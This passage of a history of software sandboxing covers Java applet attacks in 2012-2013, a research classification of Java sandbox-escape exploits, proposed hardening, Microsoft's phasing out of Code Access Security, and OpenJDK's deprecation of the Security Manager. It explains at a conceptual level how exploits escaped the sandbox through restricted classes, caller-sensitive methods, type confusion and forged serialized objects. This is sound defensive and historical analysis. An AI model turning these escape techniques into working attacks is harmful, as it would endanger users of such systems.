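Criminals could attack Java without finding flaws themselves by using exploit packs. *Java under attack*, by the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, describes these as sets of ready-made exploits with a control panel. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a particular flaw. The pack detected which version of Java a visitor had and chose an exploit that worked on it. Gorenc, an HP researcher quoted in eWeek's *Java Attacks Surge in 2013*, found that sandbox bypasses were by far the most common type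 of flaw these packs exploited. Attackers preferred them because an applet could trick the Java library into switching off the Security Manager without corrupting memory, so they didn't have to defeat the operating system's protections against memory corruption.

### Attacks on browser users in 2012 and 2013

The first of these attacks to get wide attention was Flashback, a malicious program for Apple computers that had circulated since September 2011 disguised as an Adobe Flash update. *Mac OS X Report* (ABC News, 2012) says that later versions installed themselves through flaws in Java. When Apple patched its version of Java in early April 2012, exploit packs were already using one of the flaws against Windows users (Krebs on Security, 2012). By early April, Flashback had spread to more than 600,000 machines, a figure Kaspersky Lab confirmed to Burt (2012) in *Flashback Mac Trojan Shakes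 Apple Rep of Invulnerability*. The total doesn't separate machines infected through Java from those whose owners had installed the fake update.

Browser makers began to block old versions of Java. In April 2012, Mozilla made Firefox on Windows disable Java versions with a known critical flaw (*Blocklisting Older Versions of Java*, 2012), and in August it extended the block to newer versions (*New Java Blocklist*, 2012). Users could override the block. The comments under the April announcement show why a complete ban would have been difficult. A bank employee complained of having to guide older customers through the Java update by telephone, and a reader in Denmark wrote that everybody there used Java for online banking. Other commenters worked for companies whose internal programs ran only on one old version.

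Blocking old versions could not help when the newest version was vulnerable too. In August 2012, the US government's Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT) warned in *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability* that an applet could grant itself permission to run any code. On 10 January 2013, US-CERT issued another alert under the same title about a different flaw, which attackers were already using and Oracle had not patched. *Java software said to put computers in peril* (2013) reports that the Department of Homeland Security, to which US-CERT belonged, wrote that it was "currently unaware of a practical solution" and recommended disabling Java in browsers. Australia's response team, AusCERT, went further in its own *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability* (2013), advising users to uninstall or disable Java where possible.

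Apple and Mozilla moved to block Java, according to Engadget's *US-CERT warns users to disable Java in web browsers* (2013). Mozilla used Click to Play, a Firefox feature that loaded Java only if the user clicked to allow it. Coates (2013) explained in *Protecting Users Against Java Vulnerability* that this would stop attacks that began as soon as someone opened a page.

On 13 January Oracle released an emergency update for this flaw and a second one, both of which it rated 10.0 for severity, the highest score on the standard scale. The update also changed Java's default settings so that unsigned applets always needed the user's approval to run. In *Oracle Updates Java But Security Experts Say Bugs Remain* (Finkle, 2013), security experts said that computers were still exposed. The next day, US-CERT's *CERT Releases Oracle Java 7 Security Advisory* (2013) still recommended disabling Java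 in browsers for the time being, because of the number and severity of its flaws. Mozilla kept Click to Play in force for the updated version after reports that Oracle had not fully fixed the original bug. In February a request to Mozilla's developers, *Please Enable CTP for all versions of Java*, cited attacks through Java on employees of Facebook and Apple as a reason to extend the feature to every version.

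Both Oracle and Mozilla had therefore begun asking users for permission before running an applet in the sandbox. Users might still click "OK" without reading, as Wallach and colleagues had feared, but the prompt at least stopped hidden applets from running unnoticed.

Oracle pointed out that the January flaws did not affect Java on servers or in ordinary desktop programs. An attacker could exploit them only through code already running in the sandbox, so a server that ran only its owner's code was not exposed to them.

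### How many users faced attacks

Kaspersky Lab counted 14.1 million attacks using Java exploits from September 2012 to August 2013, a third more than in the previous twelve months. The attacks targeted more than 3.5 million users, out of more than 40 million whose computers supplied data. The count includes only attacks that the company's own products detected, so it measures attempts rather than successful attacks and excludes people who didn't use those products.

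Over the same period, the number of newly reported Java vulnerabilities rose from 51 to 161. Kaspersky Lab considered most of them no great threat and singled out six as the most dangerous. Six weeks after the newest version of Java was released, only 42.5% of the Java users in Kaspersky's network had it, which helps explain why exploit packs could keep using flaws Oracle had already fixed.

Kerner (2014) reported in *Java Primary Cause of 91 Percent of Attacks* that Cisco, a maker of network equipment, had named Java as the primary cause of 91% of attacks in 2013. Researchers who later cited Cisco's figure described it as a share of web exploits, which excludes other common attacks such as tricking people into opening an infected program.

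### Collecting and testing the exploits

In *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), Holzinger, Triller and colleagues examined how these escapes worked. They collected 87 exploits for flaws from 2003 to 2013. Of these, 64 targeted Oracle's version of Java, 22 IBM's and one Apple's. To test each exploit meant to disable the sandbox, they installed the default Security Manager, ran the exploit and checked whether the reference to the Security Manager had become null. They tested the others by hand.

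The researchers discarded the exploits they could not get to work, reduced the rest to their essential code, and merged those that did the same thing in the same way. Of the 61 that remained, 56 escaped the sandbox completely, three revealed information that restricted code should not see, and two made the program or machine unusable.

Of the original 87 exploits studied by Holzinger and colleagues, 52 came from Security Explorations, a research company that had published them to demonstrate flaws. Another 22 came from Metasploit, a toolkit for security testers. The counts therefore show which weaknesses researchers could exploit, not how often criminals used each one against browser users, and they lean towards one company's methods. Holzinger and colleagues describe the exploits as found "in the wild", although that phrase usually refers to real attacks.

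Three analysts broke each exploit down into steps and grouped the steps into nine weaknesses. Most exploits combined several weaknesses, so the counts add up to far more than 61:

| Weakness | Exploits | What it gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Use of restricted classes | 32 | Powerful internal functions of the library |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | 31 | Classes that the class loader should refuse to supply |
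| Definition of privileged classes | 31 | A class of his own with all permissions |
| Reflection | 28 | Private fields and methods of other classes |
| Confused deputies | 22 | Calls that appear to come from the library |
| Caller-sensitive methods | 22 | Special treatment meant for the library |
| Method handles | 21 | Objects that give access to methods and fields |
| Serialization and type confusion | 9 | Objects with forbidden contents or the wrong type |
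| Privileged code execution | 7 | Code that passes every permission check |

Holzinger and colleagues then sorted the exploits by how they combined these weaknesses. In 31 exploits, which they call restricted-class attacks, the attacker took several steps to reach and use an internal library class. Another 28 were single-step attacks, which needed only one flaw. The remaining two were information-hiding attacks, which combined flaws to reach private data and switch off the checks.

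### Borrowing the library's class loader

Java's library contains classes intended only for its own use. Some can create new classes with all permissions or read and change private fields. Java puts these classes in restricted packages, which class loaders do not supply to untrusted code.

This arrangement was weak because many functions in the restricted classes did not check permissions themselves. Once a program had a reference to a restricted class, it could use the class freely. Holzinger and colleagues compare such references to capabilities, which every holder has to guard.

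In a typical restricted-class attack, the spelling checker would first get hold of a restricted class, then gain access to one of its methods, and finally call that method to define a new class of its own in the system domain. The new class would have every permission, so it could call `doPrivileged` and switch off the Security Manager. In 22 of the 61 exploits, the attacker used a restricted class to create a privileged class in this way.

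For the first stage, attackers often used caller-sensitive methods, which behave differently depending on the code that calls them. One of these, `Class.forName`, finds a class by name using the class loader of its immediate caller. If the spelling checker calls it to find a restricted class, the checker's own loader blocks the request. But if the checker can get a library class to make the same call, the method uses the library's loader, which can supply any class in the platform. LinkDemand in .NET had a similar weakness.

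The attacker therefore needed a library class that would make the call for him. Nine exploits relied on nearly the same mistake. A library class had a public method that accepted a reference to another method and called it, always on the library's own object. Java ignored that object if the method was static, because a static method belongs to a class and needs no object. The spelling checker could therefore pass a reference to `Class.forName` or any other static method, and the library would call it. A reviewer who overlooked this would reasonably conclude that callers could reach only the object's own methods.

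Four other exploits used a flaw in method handles, objects through which a program can call a method. When code called a method this way, the runtime was supposed to skip its own helper frames on the stack and identify the code that had started the call. It failed to skip one of these frames, so a caller-sensitive method identified its caller as a trusted library class instead of the spelling checker.

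Twenty-two exploits combined a confused deputy with a caller-sensitive method to load a class or access its methods. The library acting as the deputy had not called `doPrivileged`, and its programmers may not have known that other code could use its rights. Holzinger and colleagues estimate that changing or replacing a few caller-sensitive methods would have stopped all 22. However, an attacker might have made some of them work again by using another flaw in place of the blocked step, since 11 other exploits loaded forbidden classes without a confused deputy.

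### Reaching the Security Manager's own data

Attackers could also use type confusion to set the reference to the Security Manager to null, but the two exploits that relied on type confusion alone targeted other private data. For example, Java stores the protection domains that apply to code in an object called an access control context. An attacker can write a false context class with similar but public fields. If the runtime treats the real object as an instance of the false class, the attacker can change the object's private fields. Two more exploits combined type confusion with serialization.

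Serialization turns an object into a sequence of bytes so that a program can store it and rebuild it later. The attacker can prepare an object on his own computer, where no Security Manager restricts him, and set its private fields to any values. He then puts the bytes in his applet. When the victim's runtime rebuilds the object, it contains values that the applet could not have set inside the sandbox. Seven exploits used serialization, including the two that combined it with type confusion.

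Attackers could also reach private fields through reflection, which let callers with permission remove Java's normal protection of those fields. One of the two information-hiding attacks used one flaw to find the field that holds the Security Manager and another to make it writable, then set it to null. It did not rely on type confusion, which appears in only four of the 61 exploits, while 28 used reflection to reach fields and methods that should have been closed to them.

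In the other information-hiding attack, the attacker created an object that stored an instruction to turn the Security Manager off, instead of changing the Security Manager's field directly. Java allowed the object because it also recorded the limited permissions of the code that created it, which would normally make the instruction fail. The attacker replaced that private record with one that held all permissions, then ran the instruction.

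### The growing list of restricted packages

Holzinger and colleagues counted four restricted packages in Java 1.7.0, not including the packages nested inside them. Update 11, the emergency release of January 2013, had eight, and 1.8.0u92, the current version in 2016, had 47.

They call the increase "a dangerous trend" because each package contains classes that the library must never leak. The increase can also be read more favourably, because untrusted code could load any package that was not on the list, so each addition blocked direct access to some internal classes. However, Java protected a package only after a programmer had recognised it as dangerous.

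The list could not protect a class that Java exposed by another route. One restricted class, `SunToolkit`, had a method that gave access to private fields. Any program could get a reference to `SunToolkit` without exploiting a flaw, because the runtime stored an instance of one of its subclasses in a public field and the program could ask for that subclass's parent. Frequently used exploits relied on defects in `SunToolkit`.

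Sun had chosen stack inspection, but restricted packages brought back a form of name space management for the library's internals. Attackers then used reflection and method handles to get around it, much as Wallach and colleagues had feared.

### Which failures belonged to stack inspection

Stack inspection was only partly responsible for these escapes. It failed most directly in the seven cases of privileged code execution, where hostile code passed a full search of the stack.

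In four of the seven, all on IBM's version of Java, a library class explicitly raised its privileges and then called a method that the attacker had chosen. The search stopped at the library's assertion, as its designers intended. Library authors made these mistakes, but the rule allowed any library author to make them. Holzinger and colleagues thought automatic analysis could probably find such simple errors.

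The other three exploits used trusted method chaining, in which a thread runs code supplied by the attacker while none of the attacker's classes are on the thread's stack. For instance, the spelling checker could give a script to a trusted class that evaluates it later. Every frame on the stack then belongs to the library, so every permission check succeeds. Java takes a snapshot of the stack when one thread creates another, but this doesn't help if only trusted code is on the stack at that moment. The exploits worked because the check ignores code that has already returned, a gap that Abadi and Fournet had described in 2003.

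Most of the other exploits bypassed the search. An attacker who confuses two types, rebuilds a forged object or obtains a restricted class does not need to pass a permission check until he already controls the outcome. Of the exploits, 28 could reach fields or methods that Java was supposed to make inaccessible. The same flaws would therefore have threatened a capability system in Java, which would also have relied on private fields.

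Caller-sensitive methods are harder to classify. A method that checks only its immediate caller doesn't perform stack inspection, so its failure is not a failure of the stack inspection rule itself. But Java's developers wrote many of these methods partly because the full search was slow and inconvenient, so some of the blame for the resulting holes still lies with the rule.

### The proposal to remove the shortcuts

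Oracle and IBM mostly patched one hole at a time. An exploit for a flaw in Java 7 from 2013 still worked, with minor changes, on Java 8 in 2016. In 2017, Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues proposed a broader repair in *Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation*. They focused on what they call shortcuts, places where a library method skips the stack search if its immediate caller looks trustworthy.

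Suppose Java's library has a method that opens any file, but searches the stack only when its immediate caller is outside the library. At first the library calls it only to read its own settings, which is safe. Years later another programmer adds a public convenience method that opens a file under a name the caller supplies. The spelling checker calls the new method with the name of the tax return. Because the file method's immediate caller is a library class, it skips the search and opens the file. The second programmer wrote one ordinary line of code, with no call to `doPrivileged` to warn him or a reviewer.

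One shortcut in Java 7 update 25 (2013) assumed that the code requesting access was exactly four frames up the stack. The code included a comment instructing programmers not to reorganise it because that would break the count. The "ClassLoader depth" of the 1990s had also depended on counting stack frames.

Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues searched the Java 8 library for methods that examined their callers and found 86, of which 35 contained a shortcut. They removed one that nothing in the library used and changed 32 others so that they always searched the stack. The last two had to keep their shortcuts because the permission check itself called them and would otherwise have called itself endlessly. To keep the library working, the researchers then used a tool to wrap 1,399 existing calls in `doPrivileged`. Programmers adding new calls later would have to raise privileges deliberately, so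 the convenience method in the example would fail with a security exception.

The change would have stopped fewer of the known exploits than the count of caller-sensitive methods suggests. The hardening team reviewed 48 exploits from Security Explorations and found at least four that depended on shortcuts. The modified library blocked all of those exploits. The proposal didn't cover methods that vary the class loader rather than skip a permission check, including `Class.forName`, the method that attackers used most often to load restricted classes. It also didn't repair library methods that already called a shortcut directly on behalf of untrusted code. The tool would wrap those calls in `doPrivileged` along with the harmless ones, so the vulnerabilities would remain until someone reviewed them. Ideally, a specialist would review all 1,399 wrapped calls.

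Its main benefit would have been to prevent new mistakes. The four blocked exploits show how hard it was to correct the old mistakes one by one. Security Explorations reported three of the underlying flaws and, after the vendor released a fix, got three of the four exploits working again with slight changes.

By 2017, at least, the shortcuts no longer saved any noticeable time, so performance was not an obstacle to removing them. Holzinger and colleagues ran twelve programs from a standard benchmark suite 250 times each, after 750 warm-up runs, and none became more than about 1% slower. With the Security Manager on, the median time for a single call to one of the changed methods rose from 0.45 to 2.05 microseconds, which was too little to affect a whole program. The added calls to `doPrivileged` also ended most searches after a few frames.

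In the same measurements, turning on the Security Manager in the unmodified library made five of the twelve programs take between 8% and 29% longer and changed the times of the other seven by less than 4%. The policy in these tests granted every permission to all code, so a restrictive policy might have produced different results.

Existing policies were a bigger difficulty. Some applications would have needed new permissions for operations that a shortcut had previously allowed, and Java's reflection permissions were too coarse to replace the shortcut exactly. For example, a program might previously have been able to inspect only classes from its own loader. Under the modified library, its administrator would have to let it inspect all classes or none, so keeping the program working could require giving it more access than before. The team considered the added danger very limited.

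Oracle's security team was considering the change when the paper appeared. In a later experiment, Holzinger and Boden (2021), in *A Systematic Hardening of Java's Information Hiding*, strengthened the protection of private fields and methods. Their changes blocked 84% of the attacks in their sample that relied on illegal access to those fields and methods, and slowed programs by less than 2% on average. By then Java no longer ran applets, and OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager the same year.

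## Microsoft's withdrawal in stages, 2005 to 2020

Microsoft began to simplify CAS in 2005, three years after releasing it. It first gave applications an easier way to restrict their plug-ins, but in doing so gave up the finely graded permissions that CAS was designed to provide.

### Two grant sets per domain

In the original system, every assembly in an application domain could have its own grant set. Suppose Ann's editor loads two plug-ins, a spelling checker and a translator, into one domain. The spelling checker may read only its dictionaries, while the translator may also read Ann's documents and connect to a server. The translator keeps the last document in memory, and one of its public methods returns the text. If Ann last translated a letter about her taxes, the spelling checker can call that method and read the letter. No permission check stops it, because the translator opened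 the file earlier under its own permissions.

The translator's developer had little reason to expect an attack from another plug-in. Dai notes that developers did not usually check partially trusted code for such weaknesses, which left "middle trust" assemblies exposed to those with the lowest trust. He doubted anyone could be certain that every combination of calls was secure. If n assemblies have n different grant sets, they can form n(n − 1) caller-callee pairs with different rights. Five assemblies give 20 pairs, not counting longer chains of calls.

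The .NET Framework 2.0 let programmers create a domain with at most two grant sets. Shawn Farkas, an engineer on the runtime security team, introduced the feature in August 2005 in Microsoft's *The Simple Sandboxing API*. The programmer supplies one set of permissions and a list of assemblies to trust fully:

```
create domain "Plug-ins":
    permissions: run, read the dictionaries
    full trust:  the editor's plug-in library
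```

Assemblies in the Global Assembly Cache, a store of libraries shared by all .NET programs on the machine, also receive full trust. Every other assembly in the domain gets the listed permissions. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the fully trusted code that plug-ins can call. According to Microsoft's *5 Reasons to Choose Simple Sandboxing*, the new method took about half as much code as the old one.

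These domains ignored the machine's policy levels, so a plug-in received exactly the permissions that the programmer had listed. Microsoft's *A Closer Look at the Simple Sandboxed AppDomain* explains that ClickOnce, Microsoft's system for installing programs over a network, depended on this. A ClickOnce developer listed the permissions a program needed and tested it with them. If an administrator's policy had then removed one, the program could have failed on the user's machine after passing every test.

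The disadvantage was that all the plug-ins in a domain shared one grant set. If the translator needed network access, the spelling checker got it too, unless the editor gave each plug-in its own domain. No one could restrict a library in the Global Assembly Cache either. When a user asked how to sandbox another company's library that installed itself there, Farkas replied that there was no way.

### Programs on a network share

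The machine-wide policy still applied to programs that users started themselves. So many people had seen their programs fail after moving them to a network share that Farkas wrote Microsoft's *My application works from my local machine but throws a SecurityException* (2003) about the problem.

In 2007, Microsoft polled its customers about the restrictions on running .NET programs from network shares. In the explanation accompanying its *Poll*, Microsoft argued that anyone who starts a program from a share already trusts the share, because a native program there can do anything the user can, so blocking only .NET programs served no useful security purpose. *NET Framework 3.5 SP1 allows managed code to be launched* (2008) reports that the poll revealed "quite a bit of customer deployment pain", and that the company decided to fix the problem after much deliberation.

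The fix, released in 2008, changed the evidence while leaving the policy in place. When a user started a program from a network share, the runtime now recorded its zone as My Computer, which gave it full trust. Microsoft's *FullTrust on the LocalIntranet* explains that the change also covered assemblies in the same directory as the program, but not in subdirectories. If the editor kept its plug-ins in a subdirectory, the editor became fully trusted while the spelling checker still had only intranet permissions.

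### The end of machine-wide policy

In 2010, .NET Framework 4 turned off machine-wide policy by default, so any .NET program that a user started directly had all of that user's rights, wherever the file was stored. In Microsoft's *Security Policy in the v4 CLR*, Farkas justified this with the same argument about native programs. Dai concluded that a machine-wide policy belonged in the operating system, where it would apply to every program.

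This is a strong argument against using Code Access Security to restrict malicious programs, because an attacker can write them in native code. It is weaker for non-malicious programs with bugs. A policy that denied the .NET editor network access would have limited the damage from a bug in the editor, regardless of what native programs could do. But the default policy had never restricted programs on the local disk, so few users lost this protection.

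Each version of the runtime also had its own policy settings, so an administrator who had written an elaborate policy for version 1.1 had to recreate it by hand for version 2.0. Microsoft's own tools for extending Office had the same problem. They stored their permissions in the version 1.1 policy, so those permissions were in effect lost when a user installed version 2.0.

Applications could also overwrite each other's settings. Developers often distributed a policy as an installation package containing a snapshot of all the settings on their own machine. If two applications came with such packages, installing the second replaced the settings of the first. Microsoft warned that the cause could be very hard to trace, since the user might not open the first application until long afterwards.

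Microsoft recommended replacing CAS policy with two Windows features, Software Restriction Policies and AppLocker, which let an administrator decide which programs may run. Both also cover native programs, but they cannot let an editor run while blocking its access to the user's tax return.

CAS policy had restricted code that a program loaded from a web address. With the policy turned off, that code would have run with full trust, so the runtime would not load it unless the developer changed a setting that Microsoft had labelled with a warning. Another setting restored the old policy for a single process.

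.NET Framework 4 also ignored developers' lists of permissions that their assemblies could use or would refuse. Microsoft's *Security Changes in the .NET Framework 4* explains that developers who listed optional permissions often didn't realise that they were refusing everything else. A list of refused permissions relied on its author knowing which permissions were dangerous, and it did not cover permissions that Microsoft added later. Both kinds of list could also give an assembly a third grant set in a domain that was supposed to have only two.

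### Transparent, Safe Critical and Critical code

The two-set domain settled what the spelling checker could do by itself, but the editor still had to offer it some services that needed more rights. Microsoft's answer was security transparency, which divides code into three kinds. If the editor lets plug-ins save word lists in one directory, its library might contain these methods:

| Kind | Method in the editor's library | What the method may do | Who may call it |
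|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Sort a word list | Only what the domain's permissions allow | Any code |
| Safe Critical | Save a word list in the plug-in directory | Anything, but it must check the request first | Any code |
| Critical | Write any file | Anything | Only Critical and Safe Critical code |

The runtime treats all partially trusted code as Transparent, even if its author has marked it otherwise. To save `list.txt`, the spelling checker calls the Safe Critical method, which checks the name and then calls the Critical method to write the file. If the spelling checker calls the Critical method directly, the runtime raises an exception when it first translates that call into machine code. It doesn't need to search the stack, and the spelling checker cannot get around the rule with an Assert because Transparent code may not use one.

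Microsoft had first used transparency to reduce the work of its own security reviews. Dai's *Security In Silverlight 2* explains that its teams had to audit the whole of every library they opened to partially trusted callers, although much of each library was harmless. Under the new scheme they could skip the Transparent parts. In .NET 2.0, however, the rules applied only within an assembly, and any public Critical method counted as safe for outside callers. Breaking a rule usually led only to an ordinary permission check. In an example from Microsoft's *Transparency as Enforcement in CLR v4*, a Transparent method's call to native code succeeded if the whole stack had full trust and failed if the method was running in a restricted domain.

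The stricter version came from Silverlight, Microsoft's browser plug-in for running .NET programs in web pages. Every Silverlight application had the same limited permissions, so Silverlight's library did not need to check which permissions a caller had, and the designers could leave out Demand, Assert and the stack walk. Microsoft brought the stricter rules to .NET Framework 4, where different hosts (programs such as browsers and web servers that load other people's code) still gave their sandboxes different permissions. A Safe Critical method that opened files therefore still had to demand the file permission, and stack inspection remained.

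The strict version also included rules for inheritance. Without them, a programmer who wrote a Critical override of a method such as `ToString`, which every .NET object has, might wrongly assume that Transparent code could not call it. Transparent code could call it by treating the object as a plain object, much as callers had avoided a LinkDemand by going through an interface. Under these rules, the runtime rejects a Critical override of a Transparent method when it loads the class.

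Transparency reduced how much code reviewers had to check, but it did not remove the confused deputy problem. The runtime can enforce which code can call a method that writes any file, but it cannot verify that the Safe Critical method calling it checks the file name properly.

Adopting the new rules also took work. Rousos expected that libraries for partially trusted callers would need code changes. One developer, commenting on Farkas's blog, described a web control that failed because one of its classes, used only by the design tool, extended a Critical class. He concluded that he would have to move the design code to a separate assembly. Bad Echo's *NET 4's New Security Model Is a Disaster* (2012) called the model a huge improvement but advised against using it yet, pointing out that most of the .NET Framework itself did not use it.

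### The insistence that CAS was not dead

Many developers mistook the end of the policy for the end of CAS. ITWriting, a technology blog, concluded that CAS had been "too complex for humans to configure". Dai replied in the comments that CAS was "still alive and supported" and that only the policy had gone.

Farkas gave Microsoft's fullest answer in February 2010, explaining that people used the name CAS for three things: the policy, the permissions, and their enforcement through Demand and Assert. Microsoft had deprecated only the policy. Hosts still created restricted domains, library methods still demanded permissions, and programs could still define their own permissions. ClickOnce hardly changed, because it had never depended on the policy at run time.

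Farkas also wrote that Microsoft was still investing in making partially trusted code safer. So in 2010 the company still supported a sandbox inside the process, but the host, rather than the machine's administrator, decided what the sandboxed code could do.

### Escapes from partial trust

In May 2012 Microsoft released a patch for two flaws in the .NET Framework's serialization and rated the patch Critical for every supported edition (Microsoft, 2012). A web page could use the flaws to run any code on a visitor's computer through XAML Browser Applications, which were .NET programs that ran in a browser with limited permissions.

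James Forshaw, a security researcher, had found the flaws. The abstract of his 2012 Black Hat talk, *Are You My Type?*, describes the patch as the largest update in the product's history. Microsoft had to correct individual mistakes and change some of the Framework's core functions, because it could not easily fix every problem without breaking existing programs.

The attacks worked on a similar principle to the Java serialization attacks. According to an advisory on the Full Disclosure mailing list, an attacker could introduce malicious objects into an application, either over a network or from inside a sandbox. The flaws affected .NET versions 1.0 to 4.0, so neither the two-set domains nor the new transparency rules had prevented the attacks.

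In November 2012 Microsoft fixed several more flaws, including one in how the Framework checked the permissions of objects that used reflection. A year later Forshaw (2013), in *Expressing Yourself*, analysed another flaw that let .NET code raise its privileges. These cases show that a determined researcher could keep finding ways out of .NET sandboxes after Microsoft had simplified the design, though they don't show how often criminals attacked the sandboxes.

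### Websites on a shared server

Partial trust was also widely used on web servers. A hosting company might run many customers' sites on one machine using ASP.NET, Microsoft's system for writing websites in .NET. Microsoft's *Code Access Security for ASP.NET* presented CAS as a major benefit for such hosting, because without it a page on one customer's site could read another site's files. Hosting companies commonly chose a predefined permission set called Medium Trust.

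In June 2012, a month after the serialization patch, Microsoft announced that partial trust did not guarantee complete isolation from other applications in the same process or on the same computer. It recommended running each site in its own process with few rights. Microsoft's *How To* guide for ASP.NET 2.0 had already recommended separate processes together with CAS, so the new advice kept the separate processes but no longer relied on CAS to isolate applications.

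A year later, Levi Broderick of the ASP.NET team confirmed that Medium Trust was obsolete. *ASP.NET Partial Trust Applications, 2002-2012, R.I.P* (Kiely, 2013) quotes him as saying that the team was closing all Medium Trust bug reports as "won't fix". The team was also removing Medium Trust support from its newer web frameworks, and applications built on them would need full trust.

The timing suggests that the serialization flaws contributed to the decision, but Kiely found surprisingly little public discussion of the reasons for it. Although he had written about ASP.NET security for years, he missed the announcement for eighteen months. He suspected that many web developers saw partial trust as an annoyance and were glad to be rid of it.

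### When CAS stopped being a security boundary

A security boundary is a separation that a vendor commits to defending against hostile code by issuing patches. Microsoft's *Code Access Security* now states that neither CAS nor transparency is a supported boundary for partially trusted code. Microsoft will not patch escapes from the CAS sandbox, and it advises against running code of unknown origin without other protection.

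The statement is undated, but other documents narrow down when Microsoft adopted this policy. In its guidance for .NET Framework 4, Microsoft gave no such warning and insisted that CAS had not been eliminated. It later added the warning to the start of *Security-Transparent Code, Level 2*, which had originally begun with the transparency rules. Microsoft was still patching sandbox flaws in November 2012. The current wording mentions .NET 5, which was released in 2020.

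Microsoft therefore probably stopped treating CAS as a boundary between late 2012 and 2020, and it may have issued an earlier version of the warning during those years. Kiely wrote in December 2013 that partial trust was still viable outside ASP.NET, which suggests that the change came later. His article is weak evidence, though, given how long he had overlooked the ASP.NET announcement.

The policy covers every version of the .NET Framework except the one in Silverlight, an exception Microsoft does not explain. A likely reason is that browsers ran Silverlight applications from any website, so users would have been exposed to hostile code if Microsoft had stopped fixing the sandbox. A company that used CAS in its own programs could at least choose which plug-ins to load.

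### .NET Core and .NET 5

.NET Core never enforced CAS, but by version 2 it included many of the CAS classes, so that developers could compile the same source code for both platforms. A program could therefore contain all its old permission checks and run without any of them working:

| Operation in the program | .NET Framework 4 | .NET Core 2 and 3, .NET 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Fails if a caller on the stack lacks the permission | Always succeeds |
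| Assert | Ends the stack walk | Has no effect |
| PermitOnly, written as a call | Limits permissions during the method | Raises an exception |
| PermitOnly, written as an attribute | Limits permissions during the method | Has no effect |

Only the PermitOnly call clearly shows that the protection is missing. Suppose a library method demands file permission before it deletes a dictionary file. On the .NET Framework, the demand stops a spelling checker that lacks this permission. If the developers move the editor and the library to .NET Core, the demand remains in the source code but succeeds, and the method deletes the file.

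Microsoft calls such cases "fail open" and cites them as its reason for marking most CAS classes obsolete in .NET 5. The compiler now issues warning SYSLIB0003 when code uses one of these classes, but the program behaves as it did on .NET Core. Microsoft's *SYSLIB0003* tells developers to delete calls to Assert and nearly all demands, and to consult a security adviser if their code uses Deny or PermitOnly, because the program may rely on a restriction that no longer exists.

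In the .NET 5 notice, Microsoft explained only briefly why it had left enforcement out of .NET Core, citing the deprecation of CAS. Farkas and Dai had given detailed reasons for dropping the policy, but these did not apply to a host that restricts its own plug-ins, a use of CAS that both had defended as proper.

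## The case for removal in JEP 411 and the objections, 2021

OpenJDK explained its decision much more fully than Microsoft had. Sean Mullan of Oracle drafted JEP 411 in April 2021, and developers were still arguing about it in September. OpenJDK cited .NET as a sign that the industry was abandoning permission checks, but this was a weak precedent because Microsoft had explained so little. OpenJDK's main argument had five parts: applets were gone, the Security Manager could not address most of the weaknesses that mattered, hardly anyone used it to protect honest code, it took a lot of work to maintain, and containers and operating systems did the job better.

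### The end of applets

The Security Manager was originally meant to restrict untrusted applets that ran when a user opened a web page, and that purpose disappeared in stages. In 2018, Oracle removed from new versions of Java both the browser plug-in that ran these applets and Java Web Start, which launched Java programs from links on web pages. OpenJDK then marked the already deprecated Applet API for removal in Java 17, the same release in which it deprecated the Security Manager.

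Ron Pressler, who works on Java at Oracle, argued in Inside Java's *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager* (2021) that servers mostly run code their owners trust, and that attackers reach them through manipulated input. Arjan Tijms, security lead for Jakarta EE, a standard for Java business servers, supported JEP 411. He told InfoQ, in *OpenJDK Proposes SecurityManager Deprecation*, that he had always found it awkward to run potentially untrusted code on one's own server.

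Some people did run such code. One developer told OpenJDK's mailing list that he ran students' programs together and had to stop them from writing files or opening network connections. The software company R3 let several applications share one Java process in its Corda 5 platform. *Sandboxes in Corda 5* (Brkic, 2023) describes how R3 used the Security Manager to keep them apart, two years after OpenJDK had deprecated it. The end of applets, by far the largest use of the sandbox, greatly weakened the case for keeping it, but these users still had code to isolate.

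### Nineteen of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses

OpenJDK also claimed that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous issues "identified by industry leaders in 2020". The description matches a list by CWE (2020), the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of flaws found in software and hardware. The CWE team ranked the weaknesses with a formula, using about 27,000 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019. If F is how often a weakness occurred and S is its average severity, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, its score is

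100 × F × S.

OpenJDK did not say which 19 weaknesses it meant, and the count depends on the meaning of "address". Suppose the dictionary server has a bug that lets a user request `../../home/ann/taxes.pdf`. The Security Manager doesn't correct the bug, but a policy that lets the server read only `/srv/dict` makes the request fail. Some other entries on the list show how much the answer varies:

| Weakness | Rank | What a strict Java policy could do |
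|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting: the server sends an attacker's script to other visitors | 1 | Nothing, because the server is allowed to send pages |
| SQL injection: an attacker adds commands to a database query | 6 | Nothing, because the server is allowed to query the database |
| Command injection: an attacker adds commands for the operating system | 10 | Block other programs, unless the server needs a shell that can start them |
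| Path traversal: an attacker escapes from the intended directory | 12 | Block files outside the permitted directories |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | 21 | Limit what the attacker can do afterwards |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption | 23 | Nothing, because permissions don't limit memory or processor time |

Four of the 25 entries are memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array. The Security Manager cannot address them, but Java's memory safety already prevents them in ordinary Java code. They account for 31% of the list's combined score, and the CWE team warns that its data may favour weaknesses common in C programs. If OpenJDK counted these four among its 19, the Security Manager still failed to address most of the other weaknesses, 15 of 21.

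OpenJDK did not discuss the other six. Its count supports the conclusion that Java needed additional defences, such as filters that reject dangerous serialized data. It doesn't show that the Security Manager was useless, because a defence can be worth having even if it covers only a few weaknesses. Containers cannot stop cross-site scripting or SQL injection either, so the count gives little reason to prefer them.

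OpenJDK cited XML external entity attacks, in which a document makes the program reading it fetch another file or contact another machine, as a problem that had required separate countermeasures. This example was less clear than it seemed, because running an application with the Security Manager automatically switched on Java's stricter XML mode, which protects against these attacks. The protection came from the XML library rather than from permission checks, so OpenJDK could offer it without the Security Manager, and it promised to investigate making the stricter mode the default.

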